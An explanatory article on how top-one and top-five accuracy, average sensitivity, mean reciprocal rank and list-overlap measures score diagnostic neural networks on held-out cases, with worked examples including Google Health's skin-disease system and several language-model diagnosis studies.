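# Top-one and top-five accuracy of diagnostic neural networks on held-out cases: what the scores show and what they do not

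## Background: ranked diagnoses and held-out cases

A diagnostic neural network is a computer program that takes in information about a patient, such as a photograph, a scan or a written history, and lists the conditions that could explain it, with the most likely first. Doctors call such a ranked list a differential diagnosis. Researchers evaluate the network on held-out cases, which they set aside before training and use only to test the finished model. They count how often the correct diagnosis comes first (top-one accuracy) and how often it is among the first five (top-five accuracy). They report both figures for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of conditions, and for language models, which write their diagnoses in words.

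### From patient data to a ranked list

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* describes a neural network as connected nodes in layers. An input layer receives the data, one or more hidden layers detect patterns, and an output layer presents the result. In an image classifier for diagnosis, the output layer has one node for each condition the classifier covers, and each node produces a raw score. The standard last step is to apply the softmax function, which turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If the raw scores are z₁ to zₙ, the share of condition i is exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)). Sorting the conditions from largest to smallest share gives the ranked list.

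*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google Health system that takes one to six photographs of the skin and 45 items of background and medical history, such as the patient's age and how long the problem has lasted. Each photograph goes through the same image network, and the system averages the results. A smaller network processes the history. A final layer combines the two and gives the relative likelihood of 27 categories (26 common skin conditions and "Other"). Liu and colleagues trained the system on the pooled, weighted opinions of the dermatologists who had reviewed each case, rather than on the usual single right answer, so that it would learn the less likely diagnoses as well as the most likely one.

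Suppose, in an invented example, that the output for a scaly patch on the arm is eczema 0.48, tinea (ringworm, a fungal infection) 0.27 and psoriasis 0.15, with the remaining 0.10 spread over the other 24 categories. If the patient has tinea, the case counts as wrong for top-one accuracy and right for top-five. Only the order matters, so the case would count the same if eczema had scored 0.70 and tinea 0.05, with tinea still in second place. A classifier also always gives a fourth and a fifth answer, however small their shares.

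A language model doesn't choose from a fixed set of conditions, and its list follows the order in which it writes them, so a grader has to convert the text into a rank. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), the model's answer has one field for the main diagnosis and another for the alternatives. If the main diagnosis matches the correct one, the case gets rank one. Otherwise the grader searches the alternatives, where the first entry counts as rank two and the fourth as rank five. In *Comparative Study to Evaluate the Accuracy of Differential Diagnosis Lists*, which tested chatbots on published case reports, two researchers read each list of up to ten conditions, decided whether any entry was close enough to the final diagnosis, and recorded its position. A chatbot that produced no list scored zero for that case.

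### How a list differs from a yes-or-no test

The standard terms for diagnostic accuracy describe tests with two possible results. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, used on two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group have the condition, compared with 5% of the second. Those figures imply the following counts.

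| Result | Ill (50% group) | Not ill (50% group) | Ill (5% group) | Not ill (5% group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 450 | 100 | 45 | 190 |
| Negative | 50 | 400 | 5 | 760 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 50 | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, which is 450 of 500 in the first group and 45 of 50 in the second. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears, which is 400 of 500 and 760 of 950. Each measure uses only one column of the table, so the mix of ill and healthy people doesn't affect it. Predictive values do depend on the mix, because each uses a row that includes both ill and healthy people. The positive predictive value, which a patient with a positive result wants to know, is the share of positive results that are right. It falls from 82% (450 of 550) in the first group to 19% (45 of 235) in the second. The negative predictive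 value, the share of negative results that are right, rises from 89% to 99%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable, but acknowledges that study design and population can shift them in practice.

Sensitivity can be applied to ranked lists fairly well, one condition at a time. For psoriasis, it is the share of patients with the condition for whom the network ranks psoriasis first, or in the first five. The other measures have no counterpart in a top-five score. A five-item list for a patient with one condition contains at least four wrong diagnoses, and top-five accuracy does not penalize them. A doctor also can't use the score to judge how far to trust a particular entry, as they could with a predictive value.

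Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016) reviewed older programs that suggest diagnoses from data a doctor types in, in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*. Most of the studies reported "diagnostic accuracy", meaning the share of searches where the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in a list of variable length. The reviewers called this "accurate diagnosis retrieval" instead, because they thought it too different from ordinary test accuracy to share its name. Their term is better, but it has not been widely adopted.

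### Training, tuning and test sets

During training, a neural network produces an output for each case, a formula measures how far that output is from the right answer, and the training program adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network may fit its training cases very closely, including accidental details such as the lighting in one clinic's photographs. The FDA glossary calls this overfitting, where a model performs very well on its training data but poorly on new cases. A score on the training cases therefore reflects both what the network has learned about disease and what it has memorised about those particular patients, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much is due to each.

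Developers need a second group of cases, the tuning set, to make choices that training leaves open, such as how many layers to use and how large each correction should be. They usually train several versions and keep the one that performs best on the tuning set. Liu and colleagues also used their tuning set to pick a likelihood cut-off of 0.1, and they dropped any diagnosis below it when they compared whole lists.

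The tuning score also overstates accuracy, though usually by less. If a team tries twenty versions of about equal merit and keeps the one that scores best on the tuning cases, that score will be partly luck. Teams therefore set aside a test set that is meant to play no part in training or in choosing a version, though information from it can still leak into development. *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists, advises using the test set ideally only once, at the end of the project. Liu and colleagues used their 14,021 earlier cases for training and tuning and their 3,756 latest cases for the final test, on which the system reached a top-one accuracy of 0.71 and a top-three accuracy of 0.93.

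The term "validation set" can mislead readers because it has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it for the tuning set, but Liu and colleagues call their final test set "validation set A". *Machine Learning and Health Science Research*, a tutorial, notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "test set". In *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) counted how 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images used the word. It meant tuning in 118 papers (58.7%), testing in 74 (36.8%), and both in 9 (4.5%). Most of the papers dated from 2018, so the proportions may have shifted since.

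EU and US regulators use "validation" differently, so a company that sells in both places would need to change its wording for each. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses "validation data" to mean data for evaluating and tuning a model during development, and "testing data" to mean data for the independent check before the model goes on the market. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers not to use "validation" to mean training or tuning, because in US device regulation it means objective evidence that a product meets the requirements of its intended use.

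Someone who mistakes a tuning score for a test score will probably overestimate the network's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that 68 of the 201 papers had no held-out test data, though they did not measure how often readers confuse the two scores. They doubted that anyone could enforce a single meaning of "validation" and asked researchers to define the word early in each paper. If a paper doesn't define it, the methods section usually explains how the cases were used. If the developers used them to choose between versions of the model, they were a tuning set, whatever the paper calls them.

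### Where the five guesses came from

The custom of allowing five answers comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest begun in 2010 in which programs sorted everyday photographs from the web into 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that labelling every object in more than a million images was impractical, so each picture carried one label. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also showed an apple, a program that answered "apple" would be marked wrong even though the apple was there. The organisers therefore let each program give five labels and marked it correct if any of them matched.

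The organisers at first used two other measures as well, top-one error and hierarchical error. Hierarchical error penalised a mistake more the further apart the two categories were, so confusing two breeds of dog counted less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the contestants in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-five error because it was the simplest. That year a deep neural network from the University of Toronto won with a top-five error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That result probably explains much of the measure's fame. In 2013 the vast majority of entrants used networks of that type.

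Dropping the hierarchical measure was reasonable for a contest, whose purpose is to rank the entrants. It is harder to justify in medicine, because mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is far worse than confusing two rashes that have the same treatment. A hospital also wants to know how often a system makes serious errors, as well as which system is best.

Later work supports the organisers' worry about single labels. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of a picture labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, and finds that missing labels of this sort explain up to 60% of models' top-one errors. But top-five scoring also gives credit when a program mistakes one object for another and puts the right name second. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) therefore looked at pictures where the program's first answer didn't match the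 label but another of its five guesses did, and measured how often that first answer named a different object that was in the picture.

### Why medicine uses the score, and where the likeness fails

Researchers were scoring lists of possible diagnoses long before ImageNet. The programs that Riches and colleagues reviewed go back to the 1960s, and across the studies they pooled, the correct diagnosis appeared in the list 70% of the time. Medicine probably took the fixed cut-off, the term "top-k accuracy" and the networks themselves from image recognition. The skin system of Liu and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. Its cut-off was three, however, because clinicians' own lists typically stop at three, as Liu and Bui (2019) explain in *Using Deep Learning to Inform Differential Diagnoses of Skin Diseases*.

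Scoring a list of diagnoses makes sense because doctors work from one. Liu and Bui give the example of a rash that could be stasis dermatitis (inflammation from poor circulation), cellulitis (a bacterial infection) or both. The doctor writes down the candidates and uses tests and treatments to narrow them. Sometimes narrowing is unnecessary, as when the list holds eczema and psoriasis and a steroid cream is a sensible first treatment for either. If a system ranks melanoma second, the doctor may still order a biopsy, a benefit that top-one accuracy doesn't measure.

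In the ImageNet example, the apple is in the strawberry picture. Liu and colleagues excluded patients with several skin conditions, so the entries beside the correct diagnosis in their test were usually wrong when judged against the reference standard's first choice. Allowing five guesses mainly made up for incomplete labels in ImageNet, whereas in medicine it allows for the model's own uncertainty, which is more lenient. The score also leaves out the harm that extra entries can do. Riches and colleagues found that long lists with many irrelevant entries worried users and could leave a doctor less certain.

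A model can name the right disease but reason poorly about the alternatives. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), language models requested clinical information one item at a time before answering. They averaged 66.6% for the diagnosis and 43.6% for their reasoning about the alternatives. Another language model marked the responses, and the researchers checked its marking against one experienced haematologist's judgement, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

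Finally, a doctor has to act on a list of diagnoses, unlike a list of labels for an ordinary photograph. In the scaly patch example, eczema is first and tinea second. Liu and colleagues point out that a steroid cream, a standard treatment for eczema, can make tinea worse. They say a doctor who sees both on the list might first examine a skin scraping for fungus, or try an antifungal cream, which would probably not harm eczema. If the patient has tinea and the doctor treats only the first entry, the patient gets the wrong cream, but the case still counts as a success for top-five accuracy.

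## How top-one and top-five accuracy are computed

To score a network, researchers find the position of the correct diagnosis in its list for each held-out case and count how often that position is k or better. If the test has N cases and rᵢ is the rank of the correct diagnosis in case i, then

top-k accuracy = [1(r₁ ≤ k) + 1(r₂ ≤ k) + … + 1(r_N ≤ k)] / N

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. *Metrics and scoring*, a manual page for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an equivalent formula that compares each of the first k answers with the correct one and adds up the matches. The top-five error that Russakovsky and colleagues used for ImageNet is 1 minus top-five accuracy.

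### Ten worked cases

The table shows ten invented patients with skin complaints.

| Case | Correct diagnosis | Rank | First? | In first three? | In first five? | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eczema | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Eczema | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Eczema | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Eczema | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Eczema | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Psoriasis | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
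| 7 | Psoriasis | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 8 | Eczema | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | Melanoma | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10 | Psoriasis | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | | 50% | 80% | 90% | 0.67 |

Top-one accuracy is 50%, top-three accuracy 80% and top-five accuracy 90%. The mean of the last column is the mean reciprocal rank, an alternative score that gives partial credit when the correct diagnosis is ranked below first.

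Top-k accuracy cannot fall as k grows, because a diagnosis in the first three is also in the first five. Going from k to k + 1 adds the share of cases whose correct diagnosis ranked k + 1. Here top-two accuracy is 70%. Top-three and top-four accuracy are both 80% because no correct diagnosis ranked fourth, and the score reaches 100% at k = 7.

Four of the ten cases (4, 6, 7 and 10) are wrong for top-one accuracy and right for top-five. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* concludes that top-five accuracy may overstate performance by masking such errors on pictures of a single object, and the same applies to patients with a single skin condition. *Rank4Class* (2021) points out that a case's top-k score equals k times its precision (the share of listed answers that are right), up to a maximum of 1. A five-entry list with a precision of 20% therefore gets a top-five score of 1.

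The score rises with k, so it is unfair to compare one system's top-five accuracy with another's top-one accuracy. *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis*, for example, reports that a skin model tested on about 100 patients had a top-one accuracy of 0.39, a top-three accuracy of 0.61 and a top-five accuracy of 0.72. Dermatologists who diagnosed remotely had a top-one accuracy of 0.72, which the model matched only with five guesses, and a top-three accuracy of 0.90. General practitioners had top-one and top-three accuracies of 0.64 and 0.76.

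A model's score can't reach 100% if some patients have conditions it wasn't trained on. In that study, 18 patients had such conditions, so their correct diagnoses had no rank and their cases counted as wrong for every k. The highest possible score was therefore about 82%. The researchers also analysed the results without those patients, but the score that includes them is more useful to a general practitioner, who can't know in advance which patients have a condition the model covers.

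### Average top-k sensitivity

Top-k accuracy gives every patient the same weight, so the common conditions dominate it. Average top-k sensitivity gives every condition the same weight. Researchers work out top-k accuracy separately for the patients with each condition and then average the results. For the ten cases above, this gives:

| | Patients | Top-one | Top-three | Top-five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
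| Eczema | 6 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Psoriasis | 3 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average top-k sensitivity | | 28% | 56% | 67% |
| Top-k accuracy | 10 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The network has a top-five accuracy of 90% although it missed the only melanoma. Its average top-one sensitivity is 28%, because every correct first answer was eczema.

Let p be a condition's share of the patients, s the network's top-k sensitivity for it, and C the number of conditions. Top-k accuracy is the sum of p × s over all conditions, and average top-k sensitivity is the sum of s / C. Accuracy minus average sensitivity is therefore the sum of (p − 1/C) × s, which is positive when the network does better on conditions that are more common than average. The two scores are equal if the network does equally well on every condition or if every condition has the same number of patients.

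When each condition has equal weight, the average can vary considerably by chance if there are few patients per condition. The single melanoma patient accounts for a third of the average, so a different answer for that patient would raise average top-five sensitivity from 67% to 100%, while top-five accuracy would rise only from 90% to 100%.

scikit-learn calls the top-one version "balanced accuracy" and warns that researchers haven't settled on a definition for more than two classes. It lists two others under the same name. One of them takes the lower of precision and sensitivity for each class before averaging, which can give a much lower result. A paper that reports balanced accuracy therefore needs to print its formula.

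### What guessing would score

If a program picks k different conditions at random from the C it covers, each condition has a k / C chance of being listed. The expected top-k accuracy is therefore k / C, whatever mix of those conditions the patients have.

| Conditions covered | Top-one by chance | Top-three by chance | Top-five by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | 50% | 83.3% |
| 27 | 3.7% | 11.1% | 18.5% |
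| 400 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 1.25% |

With six conditions, top-five accuracy is the share of cases in which the network does not rank the correct diagnosis last. A score of 90% would be poor, since random lists average 83%. With 400 conditions, random lists average only 1.25%, so 90% would be far above chance. One way to compare the two scores is to subtract the chance score from each and divide by the difference between a perfect score and chance, (score − chance) / (1 − chance), as scikit-learn does in its adjusted version of balanced accuracy. This gives 0.40 for the network with six conditions and 0.90 for the one with 400.

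Chance matters much less when people or language models answer in their own words. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, doctors named skin diseases from photographs without knowing which ones would appear, so random guessing would have scored close to 0%. Board-certified dermatologists scored 27% top-one and 38% top-three, and primary care physicians scored 14% and 19%. If a classifier had only six conditions to choose from, guessing would score about 17%, and a score of 27% would be only modestly better than chance.

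*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* tested language models and Exomiser, an older program for diagnosing rare diseases, on 5,213 rare-disease cases. Exomiser put the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, in the first three in 46.3% and in the first ten in 58.5%. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, did so in 23.6%, 31.2% and 36.8%. If there were 5,000 possible diseases, ten random guesses would include the correct one 0.2% of the time, so both were far above chance. Medfound-176B, a medical language model, scored 0.25% for the first ten, about what guessing would achieve. Exomiser's lead over o1-preview also depended on how many answers were counted, growing from 12 percentage points for the first answer to 22 for the first ten.

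A program that always lists the k most common conditions, in the same order for every patient, is a harder baseline to beat than random guessing. Its top-k accuracy is the combined share of patients with those k conditions. Suppose a network covers 400 conditions, but the five most common account for 14%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 6% of patients. The fixed list has a top-five accuracy of 50%, forty times that of random guessing, without using any information about the patient. A long list of conditions therefore makes top-five accuracy more meaningful only if the patients are spread across them. Averaging top-five sensitivity over all conditions removes the fixed list's advantage. Its sensitivity is 100% for five conditions and 0% for the other 395, which averages to 1.25%, the same as random guessing.

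A baseline that gives the same list of diagnoses for every case can score well in small studies. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four language models 56 case histories, 28 from patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 from patients with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Each model listed three diagnoses after reading the patient's initial history. A fixed list with COPD first and relapsing polychondritis second would have had a top-one accuracy of 50%, a top-three accuracy of 100% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.75. The models' mean reciprocal ranks were 0.82 to 0.89 for COPD and 0.10 to 0.39 for relapsing polychondritis, so no model could have averaged more than 0.64 over both diseases.

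Whoever wrote the fixed list would have to know that the test contained only two diseases, which the instructions to the models didn't mention, so its score doesn't make it a better way to diagnose patients. For a fair baseline, researchers should list the most common conditions in the training data or the clinic's records and score that list on the test cases.

### Ties and lists of unequal length

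The formula needs a single rank for the correct diagnosis, but two conditions can have the same score. Suppose a classifier gives conditions 0, 1 and 2 the scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and the patient has condition 1. Conditions 1 and 2 tie for second. scikit-learn's function ranks the higher-numbered label first, according to its manual page, *sklearn.metrics.top_k_accuracy_score*, so the top two are conditions 0 and 2 and the case counts as wrong. The code of MindSpore, another machine-learning library, ranks the lower-numbered one first, which makes the case right. The same predictions can therefore get different accuracy scores in different software, and the scikit-learn page includes a warning about this.

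*Optimizing Partial Area Under the Top-k Curve* (2022) assumes that every tie goes against the correct answer, which is the strictest approach. A more neutral method is to average over all the ways of breaking the tie. If *a* conditions score higher than the correct one, and *t* conditions tie (including the correct one), the credit for the case is (*k* − *a*) / *t*, limited to the range 0 to 1. In the example, the credit is (2 − 1) / 2, or half a point.

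Ties are rare in a classifier's raw scores, which have many decimal places, but they become common if someone rounds the scores before ranking them. If a broken classifier gave every condition the same score, its top-one accuracy under scikit-learn's rule for ties would be the share of patients with the highest-numbered condition.

Lists of different lengths cause a larger problem. An image classifier can always fill five places, but a doctor or a language model may stop after one or two. Empty places usually count as wrong answers, so a doctor who writes a single diagnosis has the same top-one and top-five score for that case. A confident doctor may have good reason to stop early, since extra diagnoses can lead to extra tests, but listing more can raise the top-five score and never lower it. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking everyone for the same number of diagnoses, cutting the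 classifier's list to the length of the doctor's in each case, or comparing only first answers.

### A worked example: Google's skin-disease system

The study of Google Health's skin system, introduced above, shows how these choices affect a published result. It appeared as a preprint in September 2019 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, with slightly different numbers. The figures here come from the preprint unless the text names the journal version. The system is old, but the study is unusually useful because it reported several scores side by side.

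The 17,777 cases came mainly from primary care clinics that had referred patients to a teledermatology service, where dermatologists diagnose from photographs. As Liu and Bui describe, development used cases from 2010 to 2017 and the final test used cases from 2017 and 2018, so the test imitated using a finished system on later patients. Excluding patients with several skin conditions suits the formula, which allows one correct answer per case, but it means the score doesn't cover some of the patients a clinic has to treat.

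Liu and colleagues estimate in the journal version that the system's 26 named conditions make up 80% of the skin cases seen in primary care, which leaves 20% for "Other". If the test set had similar proportions, a program that always answered "Other" would have a top-one accuracy of about 20%, compared with 3.7% for a random guess among 27 categories. A correct answer of "Other" also does not identify the patient's condition. The journal version adds a secondary prediction covering 419 conditions, which could be more helpful for patients in this category.

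Three US board-certified dermatologists reviewed each test case and gave their own lists of diagnoses. The researchers combined the lists by a vote, which produces one answer even where the three disagreed. On all 3,756 test cases, the system's scores against that answer were:

| | Top-one | Top-three |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Average top-k sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The gaps of 0.11 and 0.10 from the subtraction above mean that the system did better on common conditions than on rarer ones. With three guesses it missed 7% of all patients, but for the average condition it missed 17% of the patients who had it. The headline figure of 0.93 is accurate for a randomly chosen patient from this service, but too high for a patient with one of the rarer conditions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024) gives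 a lower average top-one sensitivity of 0.58 for the journal version.

Liu and Bui report that the system was more accurate when it received more photographs and less accurate when the medical history was missing. They also say that melanoma and other skin cancers were too rare in the data to train an accurate cancer detector. A top-three accuracy of 0.93 over all patients is therefore very weak evidence of how well the system identifies melanoma, the condition on the list that a doctor would least want to miss.

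#### The comparison with clinicians

The researchers then compared the system with 18 clinicians, who had the same photographs and history: six dermatologists, six primary care physicians and six nurse practitioners. They used a subset of the test cases (963 in the journal version) with a larger share of rarer conditions. The system's top-one accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.67, as expected when conditions it diagnosed less accurately make up more of the cases.

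| | Top-one, preprint | Top-one, journal | Top-three, preprint | Gain from first to three (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Dermatologists | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Primary care physicians | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues conclude in the journal version that the system was "non-inferior" to the dermatologists, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, and superior to the other two groups. That seems a fair reading of the top-one scores. The system's lead over primary care physicians is 22 percentage points, far too large to be due to the scoring details.

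The lead over dermatologists is much smaller, at four points, so the way ties were broken matters. Some clinicians ranked two diagnoses equally, and the researchers had to choose one as the first answer. Suppose, as an invented figure, that in 8% of cases a dermatologist's tie for first place included the correct diagnosis. Choosing between the two at random would count half of those cases as wrong and lower the dermatologists' top-one accuracy by four points compared with giving full credit for either diagnosis. A modest number of ties would therefore be enough to account for the whole lead. These ties don't affect top-three accuracy, because both diagnoses are in the first three however the tie is broken.

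Unequal list lengths affect the top-three comparison, because the system always gave three answers and some clinicians gave fewer. If a dermatologist wrote only "psoriasis" and was wrong, the case counted as a miss, but the system still had two more guesses after a wrong first answer. The system's lead over dermatologists grows from 4 points on top-one accuracy to 15 on top-three. Part of that growth probably reflects a real strength, since Liu and Bui suggest that the system could remind doctors of conditions they hadn't considered. But part of it must come from the extra guesses, and these scores don't show how much.

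It is therefore better to compare the system with dermatologists on first answers, where they were about equally accurate. The top-three figures are still useful for judging the system itself, because in 23% of the cases in the subset its first answer was wrong but the correct one was second or third, where a doctor who read the whole list could have found it.

### Scores that use the exact rank

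Top-five accuracy counts a correct diagnosis the same whether it is ranked first or fifth. Mean reciprocal rank, the last column in the ten-case table, gives a case 1 point if the correct diagnosis is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The ten cases total 6.68 points, an average of 0.67 per case. Researchers often give no points below a certain rank. Wang and colleagues gave none below third place, which would lower the average for these ten cases to 0.63. Two mean reciprocal ranks are comparable only if they use the same limit.

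Mean reciprocal rank is helpful beside a top-k score. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested seven language models on the hospital records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases. The best, o1-preview, had a top-ten accuracy of 70.3% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.577. Yu and colleagues infer that correct diagnoses didn't consistently come first, because every model's mean reciprocal rank was lower than its top-ten accuracy. The inference is right, but mean reciprocal rank can never exceed top-ten accuracy, so the size of the gap matters most. For o1-preview, dividing 0.577 by 0.703 gives an average of 0.82 points for each correct diagnosis in the list, so most of them must have been at or near the top.

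The two figures put limits on top-one accuracy. If a missing diagnosis earned nothing, each correct diagnosis below first place earned between 0.1 points (tenth place) and 0.5 points (second place). For the total to be 0.577, the correct diagnosis must have come first in 45% to 56% of the responses. A reader can use the same arithmetic on other papers that leave out top-one accuracy.

However, mean reciprocal rank can hide large differences between networks. If network A puts the correct diagnosis first for half of its patients and omits it for the other half, while network B puts it second for every patient, both have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5. Top-one accuracy is 50% for A and 0% for B, and top-five accuracy is 50% for A and 100% for B. A doctor would want B if they check the whole list, but A if they read only the first line.

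This problem has led to a dispute among researchers who study search engines, where the measure is common. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) reports that the computer scientist Norbert Fuhr argued against ever averaging reciprocal ranks, because they put results in order but the steps between them have no fixed size, which an average requires. A drop from first to second place lowers the score by half a point, and so does a drop from second place to being absent. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that a score should represent how useful a ranking is to its user, and that usefulness can be a continuous quantity with steps of any size. Moffat's defence is reasonable for search results, but in medicine it requires someone to show that a correct diagnosis in second place is half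 as useful to a doctor as one in first place. That would surely depend on the disease and on how the doctor uses the list.

Other scores weight the ranks differently. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, which also comes from research on search engines, gives 1/log₂(rank + 1) points when there is one correct answer, or 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 for the first five places. *Rank4Class* proves that for any k above 1 this measure preserves more information about the ranking than top-k accuracy does. For k = 5, a case can earn six different scores instead of two. *Optimizing Partial Area Under the Top-k Curve* recommends the partial area under that curve, which is the average of top-k accuracy over every k up to a limit. With a limit of five, the points fall in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0.2 for fifth. The ten cases score 0.71 on the first measure (counting five places) and 0.74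 on the second. Network B scores higher than network A on both, although the two networks tie on mean reciprocal rank. The simplest solution is to report top-one, top-three and top-five accuracy together, so that readers can apply the weights that suit their own use.

### Comparing whole lists

All of these scores are computed against one correct diagnosis. When the reference standard is itself a ranked list, as with the three-dermatologist panel, researchers can use average overlap to measure how well the network's list agrees with it. For each depth d, they count the diagnoses that appear in the first d places of both lists and divide by d, then average the results over all depths. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) gives this formula and uses it to compare rankings of blog authors.

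Suppose a panel's ranked list is eczema, tinea, psoriasis, and one network's list is eczema, psoriasis, scabies. The lists share one of one diagnosis at depth 1, one of two at depth 2 and two of three at depth 3, so the network's average overlap is (1 + 0.50 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.72. A second network's list is tinea, eczema, psoriasis. It has all three of the panel's diagnoses but reverses the first two, so its average overlap is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The first network scores higher even though its list leaves out tinea.

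*Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists* (2015) lists this sensitivity to the top item as one of the method's main drawbacks. The top place counts at every depth, while the third place counts only at depth 3. This weighting may suit a researcher if the first diagnosis usually decides the treatment. If the aim is to check that the system hasn't left anything out, it would be better to count the panel's diagnoses that appear anywhere in the system's list. Average overlap also relies on the panel's second and third choices, which may be less certain than its first.

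Rank-biased overlap is a variant that lets researchers choose how much weight to give the top places. It multiplies the agreement at depth d by (1 − p) × pᵈ⁻¹, where p is a number between 0 and 1. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) explains that a smaller p puts more weight on the top, and that the result runs from 0 for completely different lists to 1 for identical ones. That maximum of 1 applies to lists without a fixed end, and short lists such as differential diagnoses have a lower one. With p = 0.85, the value in *Finding Influential Bloggers*, two identical lists of three diagnoses score only 1 − 0.85³, or 0.39. Researchers who use the measure for diagnoses have to divide by this lower maximum so that identical lists score 1.

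## Who decides that an answer is correct

Before a network's answer can be counted as correct, someone has to establish what the patient had, and someone has to decide whether the answer means the same thing. Researchers call the procedure for establishing the diagnosis the reference standard. Many machine-learning papers call its result the "ground truth", but *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that reporting guidance recommends "reference standard" where labels can be uncertain. "Reference standard" is the better term because every procedure in common use sometimes gives the wrong diagnosis.

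### Where the label comes from

The usual standard for diagnosing skin cancer is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope, but pathologists often disagree about borderline samples. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For non-invasive melanomas, an early form, all eight agreed on only 10 of 73. The panel also disagreed with the local pathologist in 14.9% of cases, so about one label in seven would be disputed in a test set that used the local diagnoses. Agreement is also poor for some other tissues. *Pattern-Anchored Diagnosis of Oral Epithelial Dysplasia* reports kappa values of 0.22 to 0.31 for grading abnormal cells in the mouth, where 0 is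 the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Follow-up means waiting to see how the illness develops, which can reveal a diagnosis that was unclear at the first visit. But some patients drop out, and others develop a new illness in the meantime. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes another problem, incorporation bias. If doctors use a biomarker to diagnose Alzheimer's disease at follow-up, a study that compares the biomarker with their diagnosis will overstate the biomarker's accuracy, because the diagnosis was partly based on it. A study would overstate a neural network's accuracy in the same way if doctors saw its list of possible diagnoses before they settled on the final one.

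Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, point out that most conditions have no single error-free test. Researchers therefore often ask a panel of specialists to review each case. A panel can weigh several kinds of evidence together, but its members may share blind spots. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, add that studies typically make panels decide yes or no, which discards any remaining doubt and can bias the accuracy estimate.

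Discharge codes are the disease codes that a hospital records at the end of a stay. They are cheap and plentiful, but their quality varies widely. For a test set, the most important measure of their quality is positive predictive value, the share of patients with a code who really have the disease. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* reviewed 280 studies of such codes, and the middle half of the positive predictive values ran from 59% to 91%. In *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*, the value was 97% for pneumonia caused by COVID-19 but only 33% for heart attacks related to it.

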